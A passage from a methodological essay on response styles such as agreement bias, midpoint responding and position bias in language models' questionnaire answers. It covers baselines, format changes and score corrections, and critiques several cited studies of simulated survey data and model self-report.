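In October 2026, *Probable but Not Valid* repeated the Lithuanian comparison with 11 newer text-generating models, 36 of the earlier ones and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option instead of text. The newer models did not do better than the earlier ones. The best newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.735 and ranked 15th of the 47 text-generating models, and GPT-6.1 Sol came last with 0.510. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored below the latest one from the August study, and in five the drop was larger than the noise. All the text-generating models ran with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered some scores, although in August more reasoning had lowered the scores of three of the six models tested with it.

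Compression and agreement remained. In this table the last three columns show differences from people in human standard deviations, and the agreement shift is the average of the other two:

| Source | End-point share | Midpoint share | Agreement shift | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.270 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.4-mini (from the August study) | 0.024 | 0.33 | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.07 |
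| GPT-6 Luna | 0.00 | 0.45 | +0.53 | −0.66 | +1.71 |
| Median text-generating model | 0.03 | 0.38 | +0.21 | −1.20 | +1.40 |
| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 0.08 | 0.29 | +1.01 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (decision model) | 0.06 | 0.27 | +2.68 | −0.85 | +6.20 |

(The medians come from each column separately, so the averaging rule does not hold exactly in that row.)

Jev agreed more than people did with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as expected from a general habit of agreeing. The median text-generating model agreed more than people did with reverse-keyed items but less with forward-keyed ones. Compression, which pulls all answers toward the middle of the scale, explains this pattern well. The employees surveyed mostly agreed with positive statements about change and rejected negative ones, so compression lowers agreement with the positive statements and raises agreement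 with the negative ones.

Microsoft-Decision-1, by contrast, averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", against 1.86 for people. Compression can't explain this difference, because it could move an answer from 1.86 toward 3 but not past it. The same pattern appears in several decision models, and *Probable but Not Valid* attributes it to the models misreading reverse-worded items.

The decision models' probabilities predicted individual answers 6% to 55% worse than the answer frequencies of other employees did. A regression on the profile beat those frequencies by only 1.0%, so using the profile could hardly improve the predictions.

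### When a model comes out ahead

In the first version of the August study, the best model, gpt-5.4-mini, scored 0.714 and the copula scored 0.688. Both scores were wrong because the researchers had recoded the human answers to reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers, and a fault in the code had left answer frequencies out of the copula's total. After they corrected both errors, gpt-5.4-mini rose to 0.743 but fell from first place to tenth, and the copula rose to 0.927, or 0.824 when fitted on other people. Checking the average answer to one obvious reverse-keyed item would have exposed the recoding error.

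With the corrected scores, the result still depends on the weights. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the indirect effect and group differences 60% of the total weight instead of 30%, MiniMax M3 scored 0.796 and the copula fitted on other people scored 0.704. This is evidence that models add something on those components, but it is weak because both components are very noisy with 100 respondents.

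*Probable but Not Valid* gave eight models higher composite scores than a group of real employees. It scored each source against only the 100 employees whose profiles the models had received. A second group of 100 real employees averaged 0.79 over repeated draws, while the best model, MiniMax M2.7, scored 0.84 and copulas fitted on the other employees averaged 0.75. On answer frequencies, however, the second group scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90. The second group's composite score was probably lower because two samples of 100 people differ by chance in their correlations and group differences. With samples of this size, the composite score can identify poor simulations but cannot rank the best models against people.

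A practical test of simulated data is whether they lead to correct conclusions about people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to each simulated sample to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. A regression fitted to human data explained 28% of the variance. Regressions fitted to data from four of the 37 models matched that, but those from 20 models did worse than predicting average performance for everyone. The copula fitted on all employees reached 30%.

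A model may also do well on one measure and do worse than a simpler baseline on another. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), who measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. Under the main settings, all six models they tested did worse than independent draws. The models in the Lithuanian study, by contrast, easily beat independent draws on the composite score. Independent draws vary widely enough to come near people with unusual answers, while compressed answers leave those people without a close match.

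The copula needs human answers, which a researcher who turns to a model may not have. A model that performs as well as a copula fitted on 163 employees could be useful to that researcher, even though it shows no special insight into people. The lookup table of Chen and colleagues draws on thousands of respondents, so losing to it matters less for someone without such data. But lacking a dataset does not justify claiming that the model understands individuals.

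Richer descriptions of respondents may improve the simulations. *Probable but Not Valid* cites work by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of 1,052 Americans. Those based on interviews predicted survey answers almost as well as people's own earlier answers did, and those based on demographics alone did worse. A fair baseline must use the same information as the model, so if the model is given a person's earlier answers, the copula should be given them too. When a known answer corresponds to the normal value z and correlates at ρ with the item to be predicted, the copula draws the new value from a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.6 and z = 1, one earlier answer moves the mean from 0 to 0.6 and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.64.

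## Reducing response styles through format and correction

Researchers can reduce the effect of a response style in advance, by changing the questions or the answer format, or afterwards, by correcting the scores. Each method works against only some styles, and a new format can introduce a different one. Didenko and colleagues quote a survey methodologist's warning that forced-choice questions "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

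### Balancing the items or the scale

A balanced scale removes agreement bias from the total score but leaves extreme and midpoint responding in place. It also requires good reversed statements, which take work to write.

Meyer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an easier alternative, which is to leave the statements unchanged and reverse the answer scale on half of the items. They had tried reversing it on every item, but this did not help. That makes sense because a model that prefers the last option still leans the same way on every item. If only half of the scales are reversed, the preference raises agreement on one half and lowers it on the other.

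Reversing the response scale on half the items can remove position bias but not a habit of agreeing. On ten forward-keyed items with a five-point scale, a control respondent that always picks the last option would then average 3, but one that always picks "strongly agree", wherever it appears, would still average 5. Reversal also removes a preference for the number 5 if the numbers stay in place while the wording moves.

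The model also has to account for the reversal. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as people from 30 countries. Most prompts gave the scale only in digits, such as "Scale: 0-10". One model, Qwen 2.5-7B, ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. Ten of these were among the 13 questions whose numbers ran against the direction of the wording.

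Wang then named the end points in words for 22 of the questions. With digits alone, telling Qwen a person's country improved the ranking of countries on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With named end points, doing so improved the ranking on all of the ordinary questions and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main comparison. The simulated individuals still matched real ones poorly, with the typical correlation within a country rising only from 0.010 to 0.079. Larger models may not need named end points, but adding them takes almost no effort.

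### Answers with nothing to agree with

Item-specific options replace the agreement scale with direct answers to a question. For example, "I often worry" becomes "How often do you worry?", with options from "never" to "always". There is no longer a statement to agree with, but a model can still favor an option for its position or label, or favor the end points or middle of the scale. Song and colleagues used a scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" for a values questionnaire. This is similar to an agreement scale, because answering "like me" means agreeing with the description.

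Models can also prefer certain words. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that, on questions from the World Values Survey, models favored "somewhat important" over "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important" regardless of its meaning. If every item has the same options, this preference affects all of them and can look like a trait. If the options differ between items, it is more likely to average out. However, changing the options can reduce accuracy. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate on one legal task when the question named both options than when it asked for a yes or no.

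A researcher can also prevent midpoint answers by removing the middle option, but a respondent with a neutral position then has to misreport it. Kreutner and colleagues summarize results in which adding or removing a middle option left only 60% of answers stable for Llama-3.3-70B and 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this instability is unavoidable, because a model that had chosen the middle option must choose another when it is removed.

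### Letting the model write freely

A researcher can let the model reply in its own words and classify the reply afterwards. Without a list of options, the model cannot favor a position, a label or an end point. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added open answers to a five-point scale for this reason, and because they are closer to how people use chatbots. But a model can still agree with whatever it reads, so questionnaires with open answers also need reversed statements.

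In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) combined the two. They took 89 political statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and had GPT-4 write a reworded version and a political opposite of each. They put all three versions to 11 models in ten ways, three times each, and collected 88,110 answers. A classifier labeled the free-text answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

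For the left-wing and the right-wing statements separately, the researchers subtracted the share of disagreeing answers from the share of agreeing ones, leaving out unrelated answers. They then calculated

political bias = (right-wing difference − left-wing difference)/2,

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, its left-wing difference is 0.7. If it agrees with 50% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 30%, its right-wing difference is 0.2, so its political bias is −0.25. A habit of agreeing that adds the same amount to both differences cancels out. Half of their sum, here 0.45, would measure that habit, so the same data can provide both estimates.

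The instruction-tuned models generally leaned left, while the base models scored around zero. Faulborn and colleagues call the base models relatively unbiased, but a program that agrees with everything or answers at random also scores zero. The base models' scores also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Asking for a number from 1 to 5 shifted the models' scores in no consistent direction, which is a reason not to treat the two formats as interchangeable.

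The main drawback is having to classify the answers. Faulborn and colleagues trained their classifier on 1,320 labeled answers and tested it on 264 more. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure combining precision and recall) when they kept only the answers it was at least 90% confident about, but this discarded about a third of the data. If the discarded answers were mostly hedged, the remaining sample makes models look more opinionated than they are. Another method compares the reply with a written description of each scale point and picks the most similar. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found that descriptions in everyday language work much better than formal survey terms, so the result depends on wording that the model never sees.

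### Choosing between equally attractive statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent compares statements about different traits and chooses the one that fits better, which makes it impossible to agree with everything. If the statements are equally attractive, the format also makes socially desirable answering harder. Socially desirable answering is a rival explanation for scores, not a response style.

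Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9. On a sample of adjectives, their ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. An optimization program then formed 30 pairs of statements, with ratings within each pair differing by at most 0.18. For example, it paired "Am the life of the party" (6.47) with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45). In this graded format, respondents indicate on a seven-point scale how much better one statement fits than the other.

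Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. They rated the same 60 statements one at a time and in matched pairs. With single ratings, the instruction to make a good impression significantly shifted scores in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, but there were only 4 significant shifts with matched pairs. Moderate shifts may remain among the other 41, because with 50 people and a correction for multiple tests, a shift is significant only if it reaches about half a standard deviation.

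Okada and colleagues also checked how well the scores recovered the assigned profiles, because a format could resist such shifts by making every profile look alike. With pairs, the correlation between scores and assigned profiles was at least 0.5 for most models, but it was often higher with single ratings. This may be partly because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. The researchers recommend single ratings when nothing in the setting encourages flattering answers, and matched pairs when something does.

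Paired statements bring back position bias. In the published list, all 12 statements about openness come second, and eight of them are forward-keyed. If a researcher presents the pairs in this order, a control respondent that always prefers the second statement will look open to experience. Randomizing the order within each pair prevents this.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, controlled for statement order more fully. They had six models rank blocks of three statements and presented each block in all six possible orders. Forced choice and single ratings both gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and lower scores for neuroticism and extraversion. They conclude that forced choice is more consistent and less affected by temperature. But they varied temperature only for forced choice, so the experiments cannot show that single ratings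 are affected more.

The consistency figures, 0.78 to 0.93 for forced choice and 0.33 to 0.85 for single ratings, aren't comparable either. For forced choice, the index measures how often a model ranks two statements the same way when their order changes. This index cannot fall below 0.5, and a control respondent that ranks at random averages 0.66. For single ratings, the index is 1 minus a seventh of the gap between the forward-keyed and recoded reverse-keyed averages. Random answers produce almost no gap, so a random respondent would score close to 1, higher than all six models. The gap is more useful as a measure of agreement bias than of consistency. If agreement bias alone caused the gap, GPT-4o's score of 0.733 would mean a bias of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale.

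The choice of format does not always matter. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either choose one of three ways of handling emotions or rate all three from 1 to 5. Every significant link between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats.

### Scoring forced choices

A simple way to score forced choices is to give a point to the trait of the preferred statement. But 30 pairs always yield 30 points, so no respondent can score high on all five traits. If the five scores have the same variance σ² and an average correlation r, the variance of their constant total is

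5σ² + 20rσ² = 0,

which makes r equal to −0.25, even if the traits are unrelated. Someone high on all five traits can also get the same scores as someone low on all five. The points rank traits within one respondent, but they cannot show which of two respondents has more of a trait. Li and colleagues gave 1, 0 or −1 for each rank, with the signs flipped for reverse-keyed statements, so their comparisons between models have some of this problem.

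Okada and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which estimates how attractive each statement is to each respondent. For a respondent with trait level θ, a statement of strength a has the utility aθ, and a is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The answer depends on the difference between the utilities of the right and left statements,

η = (a_R·θ_R − a_L·θ_L)/√2,

and estimated thresholds convert η into the seven answers. If both statements are forward-keyed and equally strong, raising both traits by the same amount leaves η unchanged. If one is reverse-keyed, η depends on the sum of the traits, so the pair provides information about their overall level.

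Matching statements for attractiveness makes such information scarce. Twelve of the 30 pairs combine a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed statement, but all twelve involve neuroticism, for which the forward-keyed statements are the unattractive ones. Once neuroticism is redefined as emotional stability, both statements in every pair are keyed in the same direction. A respondent that raised all five desirable traits equally would therefore give nearly the same answers, apart from changes due to differences in the statements' strength. The instruction to look good encourages this kind of shift, so part of the drop from 45 significant results to 4 follows from the design. A real difference of this kind between two models would also be hard to detect with this questionnaire.

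### Correcting the scores afterwards

The simplest correction subtracts each respondent's own average from its answers. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, that average contains the trait as well as the bias:

| Respondent | Trait | Agreement bias | Average answer | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, unbiased | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate, tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm, unbiased | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

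One way to correct for a model's bias toward one end of the response scale is to measure how far its average raw answer is from the midpoint and subtract that difference from each answer. If the scale measures one trait with only forward-keyed items, this removes the trait along with the bias. On a balanced scale, the trait's effects on forward- and reverse-keyed items cancel, so the average raw answer is the midpoint plus the bias, and the correction removes only the bias. If a questionnaire covers several traits with only forward-keyed items, subtracting the overall average leaves only each trait's standing relative to the others, as simple forced-choice scoring does.

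In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese listeners gave an average rating of 2.70 over 36 ratings, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. They gave higher ratings to both positive and negative descriptions, which suggests a habit of rating high. Standardizing the ratings removed this difference and kept the pattern of higher and lower ratings within each country. It would also have removed the difference if Japanese listeners had really perceived more in the music.

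A researcher can instead measure the style on unrelated items and include it as a covariate in a regression. Any trait that influences the index is then partly removed as well, for instance if training has made a model endorse everything that sounds good. Measurement error has the opposite effect. If the index equals the bias plus independent noise, the regression leaves this share of the bias variance in the scores:

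noise variance/(bias variance + noise variance).

With a bias variance of 0.36 and a noise variance of 0.09, a fifth remains.

Adding a style factor to the measurement model makes a separate index unnecessary. Before recoding, all items load equally on the style factor, while forward-keyed items load positively on the trait factor and reverse-keyed items load negatively. If every item is forward-keyed and loads equally on the trait, the two factors have identical loadings and the model cannot separate them. The method also needs many respondents, so it suits large simulated samples better than panels of a few dozen models. Meyer and colleagues note that adding extreme and midpoint responding to their model would place further demands on the questionnaire.

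Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictional people, whom the respondent rates on the same scale as itself. Suppose one respondent rates its own anxiety 4, a mildly anxious character 3 and a severely anxious one 5. A second respondent gives 3, 2 and 4. Both place themselves between the characters, so the second seems to be using lower numbers rather than reporting less anxiety. The method can correct for agreement bias and for stretched or compressed use of the scale. It also reveals constant respondents, because they rate everyone the same. But it works only if respondents use the scale the same way for themselves and for others. This is doubtful for a model trained to describe itself in a particular way, and whether vignettes work with language models is an open question.

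### When data cannot be repaired

No correction can recover a trait from constant answers, such as those given by five of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested. These models' trait estimates of 3 mean only that their answers contain no information about the trait.

If a completed questionnaire has only forward-keyed items in one fixed order, its score is the sum of trait and bias, and the two cannot be separated using that data alone. An estimate of the bias from another questionnaire can narrow the range of possible trait scores. If a model scored 3.7 and its agreement bias on similar questionnaires was between −0.3 and 0.5, its trait score would be between 3.2 and 4.0, still above the midpoint. The other questionnaire should be of the same type, because a model's bias can differ between self-reports and choice tasks.

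Correcting for response style can make results worse when a model misreads items. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that Microsoft-Decision-1, which probably misread reversed items, differed from people by −0.85 human standard deviations on forward-keyed items and +6.20 on reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting its average agreement shift of 2.68 from both would give −3.53 and +3.52, so the corrected answers would describe employees who strongly oppose change.

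Researchers sometimes store data in a form that makes correction impossible. A file with only recoded trait scores does not show how often the model agreed, and one with only averages over option orders does not show position bias. Collecting new data is usually better than making an uncertain correction, because a model, unlike most survey respondents, can easily answer a better questionnaire the next day. However, researchers can do this only while the same version is available, and providers retire versions, as happened with the Gemini preview that Meyer and colleagues tested.

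## Applying the baseline to questionnaires about inner states

Some questionnaires ask a language model whether it feels anxious, satisfied or alone. When a person answers such questions, friends and doctors can often tell whether the answers are plausible. Nobody knows what a language model's true score would be, or whether it has one, so human norms do little to help judge the score it gets. The score of a respondent that ignores the questions is still easy to calculate.

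The most relevant control respondent is a program that disagrees with every item. A model trained to deny having feelings gives the same answers to forward-keyed items as this program does. The program would get the lowest possible score on both the Beck Anxiety Inventory, which lists only symptoms, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which contains only positive statements, so it would appear free of anxiety but as dissatisfied as the scale allows.

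### A wellbeing scale under odd instructions

Tagliabue and Dung (2025) used the Ryff scale in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. The scale covers six aspects of wellbeing, such as autonomy and purpose in life. It has 42 items, half of them reverse-keyed, and a seven-point answer scale on which 1 means "strongly agree". They reworded items that presuppose a human life and presented each item in a separate conversation. Most commercial models they tried refused to answer, so they tested three Claude models and Hermes 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

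Each model completed the scale 20 times with a plain prompt and 20 times under each of five changes that should have no bearing on wellbeing. These are the average totals, on which a higher number means greater wellbeing:

| Condition | Hermes 3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 161 | 178 | 210 | 170 |
| Reply inside a code block | 165 | 204 | 213 | 191 |
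| Math symbol after every sentence | 173 | 194 | 194 | 172 |
| Flower emoji after every word | 183 | 199 | – | 175 |
| Rate an emotional dialogue first | 167 | 199 | 253 | 202 |
| Pretend to dislike cats | 155 | 195 | 236 | 198 |

(Sonnet 3.7 refused too many items in the flower condition.)

Totals can range from 42 to 294. Because the scale is balanced, every constant respondent scores 168. With the plain prompt, Sonnet 4's total was two points away from that. Its totals had a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs, compared with 13 for a random respondent, so it was not answering at random. But the total alone can't show whether it reported moderate wellbeing or had a habit of choosing the middle.

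Tagliabue and Dung concluded that the scale does not track one stable state of welfare, since most of the changes shifted the totals significantly. They were more impressed by the consistency within each condition, and compared the models to a radio that jumps from one clear station to another. They counted a run as consistent if the answers within at least four of the six subscales had a standard deviation below 2. Nearly all runs passed, except for Hermes in the flower condition.

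The paper correctly argues that a random respondent would not pass so regularly. But a respondent that always picks the midpoint has a standard deviation of zero and passes every time. One that always answers "a little agree" also passes every time, because its recoded answers are all 3s and 5s.

A change in midpoint responding could explain many of the shifts in the totals, but a change in agreement bias cannot, because the scale is balanced. All the Claude totals are above the midpoint of 168, so each model may have leaned the same way throughout and hedged more in some conditions than in others. Opus 4, for example, was 10 points above 168 with the plain prompt and 36 points above it with the code block. The researchers warn that models trained to express uncertainty may give artificially neutral answers. Midpoint responding does not explain the shifts for Hermes, whose totals fell on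 both sides of 168.

The published analysis recodes the reversed items but doesn't report separate averages for reversed and non-reversed items, so it doesn't show how much each model tended to agree. The raw answers are public, so a researcher could calculate agreement bias and the share of midpoint answers in each condition. If the midpoint share fell whenever the total score rose, a change in hedging would be a simpler explanation than a jump between self-descriptions.

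Tagliabue and Dung have more confidence in a second experiment, in which the Claude models could move between four rooms and read letters. One room held letters on subjects the model had said it liked. They assigned the subjects to rooms at random in each session, so a control respondent that always entered the same room would find the preferred letters 25% of the time. With no costs or rewards, the preferred letters made up 55% of the letters Sonnet 4 read and 42% of those Opus 4 read, but only 26% of those Sonnet 3.7 read.

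### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Many questionnaires about inner states also seem to measure something in common. In *The Pinocchio Dimension* (another version of *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) analyzed 50 models' scores on 45 questionnaires. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second only 12.0%. They interpret the first as the degree to which a model presents itself as having experiences.

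The researchers' main evidence is a ratio for each item, the variance of the models' answers as themselves divided by the variance of their answers as a typical human. The ratio was 13.9 for an item about imagining oneself in a story's events, so models disagreed about this much more when answering as themselves. Of the 80 items with the highest ratios, 65 formed a group largely about experiences such as imagery, empathy and inner speech, and this group correlated at 0.77 with the component. The other 15, many from BIS/BAS, a questionnaire about impulsivity and sensitivity to reward, correlated at −0.75. The researchers therefore saw a contrast between models that claim experiences and models that describe themselves as reacting to events.

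The ratio was 15.7 for being persistent and finishing tasks, so it doesn't measure only inner experience. A response style could also raise it. If models can predict how a typical person would answer but can't determine how an item applies to a machine, they may fall back on a response style only when answering as themselves.

The direction of the answer scales may partly explain the negative end of the component. Of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations, seven are from BIS/BAS and two are from the Ryff scale. The published BIS/BAS uses 1 for "very true for me", and the Ryff scale uses 1 for "strongly agree", so a lower number means more agreement on both. If the study kept the BIS/BAS format, models high on the component agreed more with all nine, including "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". They also agreed more with the ten items at the positive end, such as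 "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming".

Nineteen of the 20 strongest items would then point toward agreement. The same models tended to reject the other item, a statement about usually remaining calm. This is some evidence that they were responding to content, but one item out of 20 does little to rule out agreement bias.

Plisiecki and colleagues argue against general agreement bias because high-scoring models gave higher answers specifically on items with high ratios. This pattern rules out a habit that affects all items equally, but not one that becomes stronger when an item makes little sense for a machine.

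The component also had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the models' score on an inventory of socially desirable responding. This may mean that models differ mainly in how carefully they manage the impression they give. But the analysis represents each questionnaire by the main difference between the models' answers, not by its usual score, so agreement bias could be affecting both measures. Impression management and agreement bias are hard to separate even in people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites a suggestion that people agree because they don't want to contradict the assumed authority of a questionnaire. Scoring the inventory in the usual way, with separate averages for its forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, would make the correlation easier to interpret.

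One of the 45 questionnaires could serve as a control. Its eight items are about "gavagai", a made-up word, so differences between models' scores on it are unlikely to reflect an opinion or a feeling. If those scores correlate with the component, response style becomes a more likely explanation. The data are public, so the check would take little work.

### Two scales and an index of agreement

*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) splits the component into two scales. Scale A covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. Scale B covers warmth, absorption in stories, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning. According to the theory, post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, adds the self-description that Scale B measures and restricts the claims that Scale A measures.

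The researchers had good reason to worry about agreement bias. In the original data, the forerunner of scale A correlated at 0.89 with agreement bias, and agreement raised the score on 226 of the 240 items most specific to it. They rewrote many items and included reversed ones, but each new scale still has only four reverse-keyed items out of 24. On scores from 0 to 1, control respondents and models compare as follows:

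| Respondent | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Always strongly disagrees | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Always midpoint, or random on average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always strongly agrees | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Median base model | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Median post-trained model | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The median post-trained model scores close to a random respondent on scale A, so its score can hardly be read as a report of distress. Low scores are more informative, because a model can get below 0.17 only by agreeing to some extent with the reversed items. A model that scores 0.09 must have given the reversed items an average raw answer of at least 0.43, even if it completely rejected all 20 forward-keyed items. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores outside the range of the constant respondents on both scales, so a fixed habit of agreeing or disagreeing cannot explain its scores.

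The questionnaire includes six further items as checks, not counted in either score. Two are exact repeats. The others form two opposite pairs:

- "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed"
- "Most parts of who I am please me" and "There is little about myself I can be proud of"

A model that agrees with both statements in a pair scores higher on an index of agreement bias. Among the 41 models in the first round of testing, the correlation between this index and scale A ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, depending on the wording of the questionnaire, so the two share between 19% and 41% of their variance.

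A higher score on scale A may mean that a model claims more distress or that it agrees more readily with any statement. Because only four of the 24 items are reversed, two thirds of any agreement bias is added to the score. Suppose two models have a trait level of 0.35, but one has an agreement bias of 0.15 and the other has none. The first scores 0.45 and the second scores 0.35. Among post-trained models, this difference would move the biased model from about the 10th percentile to between the 25th and the 50th.

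The overlap could also arise in the opposite direction. A model that denies all feelings will reject both "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed", which lowers the index. The index would then partly measure denial, the trait scale A is meant to capture, so adjusting the scores for the index would also remove some of that trait.

The researchers mainly address this by controlling for the index statistically. In a second round, with 183 open models, this reduced the correlation between scales A and B from 0.36 to 0.03. They conclude that the scales measure different things and that response style caused the overlap. They also found that larger post-trained models score lower on scale A, even after controlling for agreement and refusals. But they acknowledge that raw scores remain entangled with agreement and that "partialling is not removal". An index of four answers is also noisy,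 and in this round the two repeated items correlated with their originals at only 0.25 and 0.49.

Another of their results is harder to explain by a fixed response habit. In the first round, the quarter of models with the lowest scores on scale A endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when simulating a typical human. A respondent that always disagrees would reject the items under both prompts. These models evidently changed their answers depending on whom they were describing, although their response habits could also differ between the two prompts.

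Agreement bias may matter more for the paper's central claim, that post-training adds the self-description in scale B. Across 67 models tested before and after post-training, scores rose by an average of 0.20 on scale B and 0.04 on scale A. The paper's checks on the rise in B address the small number of developers but not agreement bias. The scale A results suggest that agreement also rose. Scores on its forward-keyed topics rose by 0.09 to 0.20, while the score for the reversed items fell by 0.22. If that fall is measured after recoding, the only reading that fits the small overall rise, the post-trained models agreed more with both statements about distress and statements about staying calm.

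With 0.10 for the forward-keyed items, the estimators for trait and bias give a rise in agreement bias of (0.10 + 0.22)/2 = 0.16 and a fall in the trait of 0.06. If agreement bias rose by the same amount on scale B, it would account for about 0.11 (two thirds of 0.16) of the 0.20 rise in B. This estimate is rough because the reversed items of scale A include following rules and avoiding gossip, which training may promote directly.

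Agreement bias can't explain the whole difference between the scales, however. Both have the same keying balance, so a uniform rise in agreement would raise both scores equally, but scale B's score rose by 0.16 more than scale A's. Post-training therefore seems to have changed what models claim about themselves, even if the change in each scale is uncertain.

### Separating denial from disagreement

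Reversed items are necessary in any questionnaire about inner states, but they can't always distinguish a model that denies having feelings from one that disagrees with everything. Comparable statements about plain facts can:

| Respondent | "I feel anxious" | "I feel relaxed" | "I can write in French" | "I can write only in French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always disagrees | No | No | No | No |
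| Denies all feelings | No | No | Yes | No |
| Describes itself as calm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The factual statements should use the first person and the same answer scale as the other items, with equal numbers of true and false ones. Suppose a model averages 1.5 on statements about distress and 2.0 on statements about calm, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its estimated agreement bias is −1.25, and its estimated trait is 2.75, which a reader might take for moderate anxiety. If it averages 4.8 on true facts and 1.2 on false ones, its bias on facts is zero, so it is better described as rejecting both kinds of feeling than as disagreeing with everything. If it averages 3.6 on true facts and 1.1 on false ones, its bias on facts is −0.65, and about half of its apparent rejection of both feelings may be a general habit of disagreeing.

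A baseline that uses only easy facts may underestimate the effect of response style if models, like people, rely on it more when they are uncertain. Adding facts that a model is unlikely to know, such as whether its training data contained more Danish than Norwegian, would show how it answers when unsure about something other than feelings. Researchers who vary the prompt should include the factual statements in every condition. If an emotional dialogue also changes a model's ratings of its language skills, the dialogue has probably affected how the model uses the answer scale.

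A report should also give the results for each opposite pair. In the human sample of *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), 139 of 515 people answered at least two of five pairs of self-esteem items inconsistently. Of these, 95 reached two only because of one particular pair, and the researchers suspected its wording rather than careless answers. The index for scales A and B has only two pairs, so a similar problem with one pair would affect half of the measure.

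## What remains possible after a model beats the baseline

If a model passes the shuffle test on a balanced scale, with the items in random order and the answer scale shown in both directions, we can reject the hypothesis that its answers are unrelated to which items are reverse-keyed. Something in the statements must have influenced the answers in the direction that the scoring counts as the trait, but the test does not show what it was.

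A simple word-matching program could also beat the baseline. It would answer 5 to statements containing pleasant words such as "careful" and "calm", and 1 to statements containing unpleasant words such as "messy" and "worry". On balanced scales it would score 5 for conscientiousness and 1 for neuroticism, although it doesn't behave carefully or calmly. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that a trait exists. It also doesn't show that the score would stay the same under another prompt, or that the score is related to what the model does.

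If a model fails to beat the baseline, the questionnaire gives no evidence of a trait, but the model may still have one. A respondent that reads every item and has a trait of exactly 3 will average 3.0 on a balanced scale, as will one that gives the same answer to every item. Short scales also miss weak traits. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of one point, a model with a trait of 3.3 has about a 16% chance of scoring significantly different from 3.0 on ten items, and about a 64% chance on 60.

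### Answers that look good

Social desirability is probably the most serious rival explanation, because balancing a scale gives no protection against it. Let d be the number of points by which a respondent raises its agreement with statements that look good and lowers its agreement with statements that look bad. Most forward-keyed items about conscientiousness look good and most reverse-keyed ones look bad, so

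F = θ + b + d and R = 2m − θ + b − d.

The usual trait estimate, m + (F − R)/2, then equals θ + d. For neuroticism, where the forward-keyed items look bad, it equals θ − d. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't separate θ from d, because the two always appear together.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that a model's preference for socially desirable answers can depend on how many questions it is asked together. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4 and seven other models in batches of 1 to 20 questions, starting a new conversation for each batch. When the batch size rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its extraversion, agreeableness and openness scores each rose by about three quarters of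 a point. A fixed trait cannot explain these changes, because only the number of questions per conversation differed.

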